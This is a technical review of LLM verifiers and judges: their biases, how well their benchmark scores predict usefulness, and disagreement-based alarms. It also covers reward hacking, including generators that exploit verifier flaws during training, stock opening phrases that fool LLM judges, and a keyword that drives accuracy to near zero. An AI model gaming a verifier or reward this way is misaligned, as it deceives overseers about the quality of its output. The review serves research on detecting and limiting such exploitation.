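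Generator strength had a much larger effect on error detection. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong solutions from the small Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that they had all got wrong at least once, so the drop is not due to stronger generators failing on different problems.

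The case studies again suggest why a strong generator's errors are harder to detect. A weak generator's solutions often contradict themselves, and a verifier can detect the contradictions. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the finished solution looks sound.

These rates can make a verifier almost useless for a strong generator. Suppose a weak generator is right half the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the verifier rejects 10% of the good outputs from each.

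| | Share of all outputs that are bad | False acceptance rate | Share of accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 50% | 32% | 26% |
| Strong generator | 10% | 83% | 9% |

The verifier nearly halves the share of bad outputs from the weak generator but barely changes it for the strong one. An operator who upgrades the generator but keeps the verifier should therefore measure the false acceptance rate again.

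A verifier's own ability to solve problems helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with that ability. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the more capable verifiers. On hard problems about reasoning from text, verifiers did worse than guessing.

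Using a stronger verifier doesn't always help. GPT-4o had the largest advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on medium-difficulty problems when the generator was weak or middling. On very easy or very hard problems, and with strong generators, the two verifiers gave similar results because neither improved the outputs much.

A good verifier can also make up for a weaker generator. Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points on mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Filtering their answers with GPT-4o cut that lead to 2.5 points.

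### Combining weak verifiers

Several imperfect verifiers can do better together than any one of them alone, if the more reliable ones get more weight. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) developed Weaver, which estimates each verifier's reliability using very few labels. They drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B and scored them with 33 reward models and LLM judges. Depending on the task, the best verifier was up to 37.5 points better than the worst at selecting a correct answer, so a simple average gave bad verifiers too much influence.

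Weaver first converts each verifier's scores to a common scale, turns them into pass/fail votes and discards verifiers of little use. It then uses labels on about 1% of the questions, often five to ten, to estimate what share of answers is correct, but not to measure each verifier's accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights learned directly from so few labels performed about 20% worse on average than weights learned from all the labels.

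Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two verifiers each pass 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. Each passes 55% of answers overall. If their votes were independent of each other, both would pass about 30% of answers (0.55 × 0.55). Both actually pass 42.5%, because they tend to pass the same correct answers.

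More generally, let g be the share of correct answers, and let d be the difference between the share of correct answers a verifier passes and the share of incorrect ones it passes. A perfect verifier has d = 1, and a useless one has d = 0. For verifiers 1 and 2,

share both pass − (share 1 passes × share 2 passes) = g × (1 − g) × d₁ × d₂.

In the example, the left side is 0.425 − 0.3025 = 0.1225, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, which is also 0.1225. One pair gives only the product of d₁ and d₂. Three verifiers give three pairs and three unknowns, which is enough to find each value if the verifiers are better than guessing. Weaver finds the error rates that best fit the agreement between all pairs and each verifier's overall pass rate.

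Weaver then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. Suppose one of the reliable verifiers passes an answer that has even odds of being correct. Because this verifier passes correct answers 4.5 times as often as incorrect ones, the odds rise to 4.5:1. If a weak verifier that passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones then rejects the answer, the odds fall only to 3.6:1, or a 78% chance of being correct. Simply counting the votes would give a tie. Weaver selects the answer with the highest estimated chance of being correct.

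The method assumes that, once an answer's correctness is known, one verifier's vote does not help predict another's. Shared errors break this assumption. For example, two identical copies of a useless verifier that passes 55% of answers regardless of quality would always agree, and the equation, applied to this pair alone, would make them look almost perfect. Comparing them with other verifiers can expose the problem, but only if most of the others don't make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that each additional verifier helped less, partly because the verifiers had similar biases on hard questions.

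The table shows how often each method selected a correct answer. Majority voting picks the most common answer without using a verifier, and a perfect verifier succeeds whenever at least one of the 100 answers is correct.

| | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
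| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four fifths of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have made over the first answer. It also slightly outperformed o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time, which averaged 86.7% with a single answer. The largest remaining gap was 9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a very hard mathematics set, because few of the generated answers were correct.

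In one variant, Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitted a separate model to each group. This variant is harder to use in practice because an operator with few labels would have to estimate the ratio.

Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's estimated chance that an answer is correct. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. The reduction was about 97% when they included the computation for generating the answers. They trained the small model on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of task.

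### Self-preference, position and length

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own outputs more than their quality justifies. A high win rate for its own answers alone doesn't establish this, because a strong model's answers may be better. If a judge prefers its own answer in 70% of comparisons, and its answer is better in 70% of them, its overall preference is no stronger than it should be. Zhou and colleagues cite related evidence from Chen and colleagues, who had the same models answer questions and judge answers. The models that answered better also judged more accurately.

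Known answers let researchers test for self-preference on incorrect outputs alone, where better quality can't explain a pass. Lu and colleagues found that models that were more accurate as generators were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose text was more predictable to them. For each one-unit increase in the average log-probability the verifier assigned to each piece of text, the false acceptance rate rose by 0.46 across families and 0.24 within families.

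Some of this may not be favouritism. Zhou and colleagues showed that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch, and a strong model that checks itself faces exactly those mistakes. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally capable verifier from another family. If the model that wrote them accepted 60% and the other verifier accepted 45%, the 15-point gap would be hard to explain by how difficult the mistakes were to catch. But it could still come from a false belief that led the model both to write the wrong answer and to accept it.

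Position bias is easier to measure, because an evaluator can swap the two answers and ask again. Li and colleagues counted a judge as correct only if it picked the better answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would be right half the time in an ordinary test but score zero on this one. On the 245 items that at least one judge got wrong, the best and worst judges differed by 71 points. This gap would be smaller on ordinary items, which most judges get right in either order.

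The judges' rankings for position bias were similar across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical rankings), so an operator can learn something about a judge's position bias from an existing benchmark. But the scores themselves are less stable. When Li and colleagues moved from JudgeBench to the harder JudgeBench-Pro, the position measure fell more on average than any other measure available on both.

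To test for length bias, Li and colleagues padded the wrong answer to about twice its length without changing its meaning. Judges had to pick the correct answer both before and after the padding. The best and worst judges differed by 74 points on the same 245 items. Answers with no substance can sometimes win high scores too.

Preferring longer answers isn't always a mistake. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of preference data and found that the longer answer was more often preferred in Nectar but less often in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favors longer answers would look good on Nectar and biased on PPE Best-of-K. In Li and colleagues' test, preferring the longer answer is clearly a bias, because the added text contributes nothing and the shorter answer is known to be correct.

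A low benchmark score can also mean that a judge weighs qualities differently from the people or models that supplied the labels. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and then used reference labels to learn how much weight to give each quality. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% without changing the judges.

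### Does a good benchmark score predict usefulness?

There is fairly good evidence that a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tests was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found that reward models with higher scores produced larger best-of-N improvements in mathematics and code.

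However, the 113 models ranged widely in quality, and a correlation is much easier to achieve across such a range than among the few best models, which are usually the ones an operator has to choose between. Selecting from 16 answers is also a less demanding test of a verifier than selecting from hundreds.

Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a generator to earn higher scores. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good generators. Some high-scoring models gave poor results because they came from a different line of models than the generator, or because they had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a leading reward model's recipe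 to train a model from their own generator's line, instead of simply using the top-scoring reward model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found an even worse match on the original RewardBench. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse generators after training. Accuracy can mislead partly because it measures only whether the better answer scored higher, not by how much. Razin and colleagues, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across a generator's answers to the same prompt. If a verifier ranks every answer correctly but gives them all almost the same score, the generator has little to learn from.

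Accuracy on pairs is also an incomplete measure for a gate, which needs one threshold that works across questions. If correct answers to hard questions score 0.4 and incorrect answers to easy ones score 0.6, any threshold that accepts the correct answers also accepts the incorrect ones.

Benchmarks also go out of date as generators improve. The answers in the standard JudgeBench set were written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a verifier's score on it stays the same even when the generator in use gets stronger. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, error detection fell sharply with stronger generators, so an operator needs labeled mistakes from the current generator to know how many of them the verifier will catch.

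## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to score well

Selecting outputs by score and training on the score both favour bad outputs that the verifier overrates. Researchers have measured how much selection or training it takes before quality stops improving.

### A ceiling that retries cannot raise

Suppose a system draws answers to one question until the verifier accepts one. The generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate b and wrong ones at rate a, its false acceptance rate. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

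pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.3 and b = 0.9, this is 79% if a = 0.1 and 56% if a = 0.3. More retries make the system more likely to accept something, but every attempt has the same odds, so the accepted answer is no more likely to be right. To reach 95% with this generator, the false acceptance rate would have to fall to 2%.

Retries can even lower accuracy when the generator can answer only some of the questions. Suppose it answers half the questions correctly 60% of the time and can never answer the other half, and a = 0.1. After one attempt per question, 79% of accepted answers are right. With unlimited retries, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to every impossible question. Accuracy is then 93% on the first half and zero on the second, or 47% overall. Limiting retries avoids much of this drop, because the system gives up on questions where the verifier keeps rejecting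 answers.

A stricter threshold raises the best accuracy a system can reach only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger proportion than correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a theoretical result that this maximum depends on how the verifier behaves where it accepts almost no wrong answers, and that measurements with few samples cannot predict that behavior. Best-of-N selection has the same problem. As N grows, the selected output comes from an increasingly high range of scores, where a test on ordinary outputs contains few examples.

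### Gold and proxy scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge outputs at every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

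They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the outputs had moved from those of the original generator. The measure, KL divergence, takes each output of the optimised system, asks how many times likelier that system is to produce it than the original was, and averages the logarithm of the answer. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N selection it has a simple formula,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

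Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that two curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

- best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the method and can also depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 148 candidates.

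| Candidates (N) | KL | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 candidates gives hardly more benefit than choosing from four, although the winner's proxy score is far higher. Choosing from 16 gives 90% of the maximum benefit.

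Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger generator gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. These distances are not comparable between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL for the same improvement.

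Random error in the proxy can explain why the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varies as much as quality does, then half of any gain in score comes from better quality and half from selecting outputs whose noise happens to be high, so quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong on unusual outputs. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of β.

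A synthetic gold standard doesn't measure what people would think of the optimised outputs. The gold and proxy models both used the GPT-3 architecture, and if both overrate confident nonsense, the gold score keeps rising after human approval starts to fall. The proxy's training labels also match the gold model's preferences exactly, whereas human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Both problems would make the measured curves too optimistic. Gao and colleagues add that their generators were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and that the curves may not hold for generators that can.

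### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a share p of those outputs relevant. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, no method can raise average quality by more than

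σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The permitted divergence limits the gain up to a point. Beyond that point, the number of comparisons, M, limits it, and further optimisation can only waste effort or do harm. The useful amount of divergence grows with the logarithm of M. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is roughly ln N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons support a search through roughly ten times as many candidates.

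To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one select from N outputs, with N up to 8,192, for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

This peak rose slowly, in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 6,000 adds 0.42 to √(ln M), and increasing it from 30,000 to 300,000 adds only 0.34. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, it accounted for between 94.7% and 99.2%, even when noisy labels reversed a third of the preferences.

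The evidence for the square root is weaker than these figures suggest. A curve in ln M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for both larger proxies. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much. Aouad and colleagues simulated training by reweighting sampled outputs instead of training a generator, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

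### Verifier errors before and after training

Gold and proxy curves show average scores, so they don't show which verdicts go wrong as a generator trains. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked individual verdicts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier that graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger judges not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

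Before training, the weaker of the two training verifiers, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in each domain. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had started crediting since the previous check and counted how many of them all three judges rejected.

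| Training verifier | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The medical result for the weak verifier recurred with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These percentages count only new credits, so they are not false acceptance rates. They would rise even with a constant false acceptance rate if the generator ran out of real improvements to make. Whether or not the false acceptance rate rose, most of the weak verifier's new credits late in training were wrong. Each configuration had only one training run, so the study doesn't show how much the figures would vary between runs.

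The most common mistake, accounting for 33% of wrong credits, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was almost the same for both verifiers. An operator who examines a verifier's mistakes on ordinary outputs may therefore learn what kinds of mistakes to expect, but not how common they will become.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact answer instead of a panel. Its generator explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. A program finds every smallest set of features that settles the decision, so it can score each explanation exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against deliberately flawed verifiers and used the program to score every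 output during training.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features never lowered the score. After a generator had trained against it for 150 steps, the verifier gave the generator's explanations of 96 new requests an average score of 0.940, but their true average had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. The fall of 0.064 is modest, about 2.4 standard errors if the two averages are treated as independent. But two generators trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905, so missed improvement accounts for most of the harm.

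The same flaw did harm in all ten runs of a second implementation, though in three of them the harm was within two standard errors of zero. The harm ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 across the ten runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the first implementation, and none of the explanations Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounts for the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

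Nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi suspect that these rates understate how many exploitable errors a generator finds in training, but note that nobody has measured this directly. Wan and colleagues propose labelling outputs from the first and last checkpoints in the same way, then comparing the verifier's errors on the two sets. If experts labelled one set and a cheaper labeller the other, the difference between labellers could look like a change in the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier passes 20 of 100 bad early outputs and 45 of 100 bad late ones, its false acceptance rate has risen by 25 percentage points, give or take about 13.

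Their other proposed test is to search for outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, since training may expose only some of them. Such searches have found many when the verifier is a language model. Gupta and Joshi report that adversarial responses made of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised average false acceptance rates to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 15% for GPT-4o.

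Robotics researchers have hardly begun to run these tests. The agreement rates and training gains that Wan and colleagues collected all came from behaviour that nobody had optimised to fool the verifier. They found no attempt to search for behaviour that fools a learned robot verifier, and no shared benchmark of how easily one can be exploited. Instead, developers of robot reward models report on their own models' resistance to exploitation.

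### Which errors training exploits

Training can work despite many verifier errors if they are random. In the running example, a good output passes 90% of the time and a bad one 20%, so good outputs score 0.7 higher on average. Training methods that compare several outputs for the same task learn from this difference, which equals 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate. Random errors shrink the difference, which slows learning. If it reaches zero, the scores provide nothing useful to learn from, and if it becomes negative, training favours bad outputs.

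Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

Verifier errors tied to a feature of the output are much more dangerous than random ones, because the generator can learn to produce that feature. In arithmetic tasks designed by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut the success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar error that occurred only half the time did not cause a similar drop, because the advantage it gave was too small for training to reinforce. The generator must also produce the feature occasionally at the start, or training has nothing to reward. In a training run described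 by Gupta and Joshi, stock openings easily swayed the LLM judge, and by the end 94% of the generator's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

A verifier can also reward something harmless that isn't the goal. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct formatting. The model used the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only a third as much as that of a model trained with the true grader.

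These results suggest testing whether a verifier ranks outputs correctly, not just how often it is wrong. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The verifier that ignored extra features preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs. For verifiers with an outdated policy, the rate was only 2% to 4% in the two examples they report. Training against a verifier of this kind did no measurable harm, even though its scores were far too low.

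In the first set of runs, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, for the same amount of misranking. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.7 to 7.3 times, but overrating also did more damage in the second implementation. A likely reason is that overrating rewards the generator for bad behaviour, while underrating mostly wastes effort.

A verifier's general agreement with a better judge is a weaker guide to how well it works in training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used a range of verifiers to train generators with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. They compared each verifier with three leading models on a fixed set of answers, then used the same three models to grade the trained generators. Generators trained with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier scored,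 on average, within one point of those trained with the best verifier, and grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the three leading models.

Agreement helped identify very poor verifiers but was less informative among better ones. LFM2 24B, which had the lowest agreement of those discussed, left the smallest generator well below its untrained level. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76. Gemma was among the best verifiers to train with, but generators trained on Qwen3 8B's scores ended up below their starting level. The study therefore supports using cheap verifiers, but not choosing one by agreement alone. The three reference models may also share mistakes with the training verifiers, which would make some gains look larger than they are.

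### When the score rises and an independent measure does not

A verifier's average score equals the outputs' average true quality plus the average amount by which the verifier overrates them. If the score rises while quality stays the same, the overrating must have grown. Nobody can observe true quality directly during training, but an independent measure can stand in for it. The warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the independent measure stays flat or falls.

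Wan and colleagues divide the gain under a panel of verifiers not used in training by the gain under the training verifier. If the training score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's score rises from 0.45 to 0.51, the ratio is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2, so a fifth of the gain also appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell. They advise reporting both gains, because the ratio is unstable when the training score has barely moved.

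A ratio somewhat below one isn't alarming by itself. Ordinary random error accounts for part of every gain, and Gao and colleagues' proxy scores exceeded the gold scores even while both were rising. Whether the independent measure is rising or falling matters more than the size of the gap. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training score was still rising.

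Another model that applies the same criteria as the verifier is not a fully independent check, because it can miss the same declines in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the generator trained on the stronger verifier with the original model on medical questions. A panel of three judges preferred the trained generator on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they did not. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

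The warning sign can also fail to appear. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' verifiers checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Almost every output passed from the start, so the score stayed at its maximum and the generator learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. In one later run, training with such a verifier lowered true quality by 0.094 while the verifier's score stayed close to the maximum. A score that stays at its maximum therefore needs an independent check too.

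### What the remedies achieve

Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last one, but the training score can't show which checkpoint is best. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score peaked at the final checkpoint or within one check of it. Stopping the medical run with the weak verifier at step 200 would have kept its best HealthBench score, 0.293. The run with the stronger verifier reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end, so early stopping limits the damage from a weak verifier but doesn't replace a stronger one.

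Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that uses only the generator. They sampled ten answers per question with the rubric in the generator's prompt, then measured how much less probability the generator assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The signal can show when training has stopped helping, but not which verdicts are wrong. Because it depends on the rubric, it could miss the same declines in accuracy and concision that the panel missed.

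Developers often limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more the further the generator moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. At any given distance, it widened the gap between the two scores by raising the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Developers could use Aouad and colleagues' formula to set the permitted distance according to the number of comparisons used to train the verifier, but they would have to estimate its constants by experiment on their own task.

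In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, using a stronger verifier greatly reduced the loss of quality from training. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Training with GPT-4o-mini lowered the medical generator's overall quality rating by 2.26 points and the science generator's by 1.65, on a seven-point scale judged without rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. Because quality still fell in both subjects, a developer would also need to change the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, but did not test this. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly recommend penalising irrelevant features in explanations. The exact reward they trained on includes such a penalty, and the generators trained on it cited fewer features by the end of training.

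Averaging several verifiers or retraining the verifier during optimisation may also help prevent overoptimisation. A held-out verifier detects it, but only while nobody optimises against that verifier. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by score is a mild form of best-of-N selection, so the winning score will be slightly too high. A fresh set of labelled outputs gives a fairer estimate of the chosen checkpoint's quality.

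## Disagreement between models as a warning without labels

Operators often have no reference labels for a system's current outputs. They can still get some information by running a second verifier on the same outputs, because when two verifiers give opposite verdicts on an output, one of them must be wrong.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two verifiers check the same 100 answers and give opposite pass/fail verdicts on 30 of them. Exactly one verifier is wrong on each of those 30 answers, so together they make at least 30 mistakes. At least one of them therefore makes 15 or more, so its accuracy is at most 85%. This holds for any task, even if nobody knows which answers are good.

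The 30 disagreements give only a minimum for the verifiers' combined mistakes, and the true number may be much higher. Each answer that both verifiers get wrong adds two more mistakes, and the verdicts don't show how many such answers there are. Even if the verifiers agreed on all 100 answers, both could be right every time or wrong every time.

The same reasoning applies when one verifier checks the same outputs repeatedly. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, used an LLM judge to check database code that a model had translated. The judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. At least one verdict on each of those items was wrong. An operator who wants to compare two verifiers should first measure how often each disagrees with itself, because random variation could otherwise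 look like a difference between them.

### Alarms that use only counts

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy on good answers and on bad ones, such as judging more than half of each correctly. For each possible number of bad answers, from none to all, a program then checks whether every verifier could meet the requirement given how many answers it flagged.

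Suppose there are B bad answers and G good ones, and a verifier correctly flags x of the bad ones and correctly passes y of the good ones. The number it flags is then

flagged = x + (G − y),

where x lies between 0 and B, and y between 0 and G. A requirement of t means that x must be more than t × B and y more than t × G. Looking for whole numbers that satisfy linear conditions like these is called integer linear programming. If no number of bad answers allows every verifier to meet the requirement, the alarm sounds.

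The alarm has no false positives, provided that each answer is either good or bad. If every verifier met the requirement, they would all pass the program's check when it tried the true number of bad answers, so the alarm would not go off.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested the alarm on three LLM judges that had checked 281 answers to arithmetic problems, of which 237 were wrong. The alarm used only the first column of figures below. The other two columns come from the answer key.

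| Judge | Answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 136 of 237 (57%) | 34 of 44 (77%) |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 26 of 237 (11%) | 43 of 44 (98%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 211 of 237 (89%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |

Mistral Large flagged only 27 answers, so it caught more than half of the wrong ones only if there were fewer than 54 wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo passed only 47, so it passed more than half of the correct ones only if there were fewer than 94 correct answers, which means more than 187 wrong ones. The number of wrong answers can't be both below 54 and above 187, so this pair triggered the alarm.

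The alarm doesn't identify which judge is failing, because that depends on the unknown number of wrong answers. If fewer than 54 answers are wrong, GPT-4 Turbo must be failing. If more than 187 are wrong, Mistral Large must be, and in between, both are. An operator who knew roughly how many answers were wrong could often tell which judge was failing. In this test both judges failed, GPT-4 Turbo only narrowly.

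The alarm stayed silent for the other two pairs, although each included a judge that failed the requirement. For pass/fail verdicts, the conditions above mean that, apart from rounding, the alarm sounds when two verifiers' pass rates differ by at least 1 − t. With a requirement of 50%, the difference must be at least 50 points. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo differed by 74 points, but Claude Haiku differed from Mistral Large by 42 and from GPT-4 Turbo by 31. With a requirement of 90%, a 10-point difference would set off the alarm.

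Totals also hide disagreements that cancel out. If two verifiers each pass half the answers but never pass the same one, their totals are identical. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a similar case and shows that additional equations using the verdicts on each item would detect it.

That paper also extends the alarm to judges that compare two answers and can declare a tie. Its example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's creators. The program tries all 351 ways to divide the 25 comparisons among wins for the first answer, wins for the second and ties. According to a longer version, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), any accuracy requirement above 46% for each type of verdict sets off the alarm.

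The published counts don't support this figure. Suppose the first answer was truly better in 5 comparisons and the second in 15, with 5 ties. Both graders could then have been right at least 60% of the time on each type, consistent with the item-by-item counts, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. Both graders did fall short when compared with the majority of human experts. GPT-4 matched the experts on 14% of ties, and the researchers matched them on 25% of wins for the first answer. But the disagreement between the graders isn't enough to prove that they fell short.

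The alarm's logic is sound, but there is little evidence about how often it would be useful in practice. Corrada-Emmanuel presents the MT-Bench example only to show how the method works.

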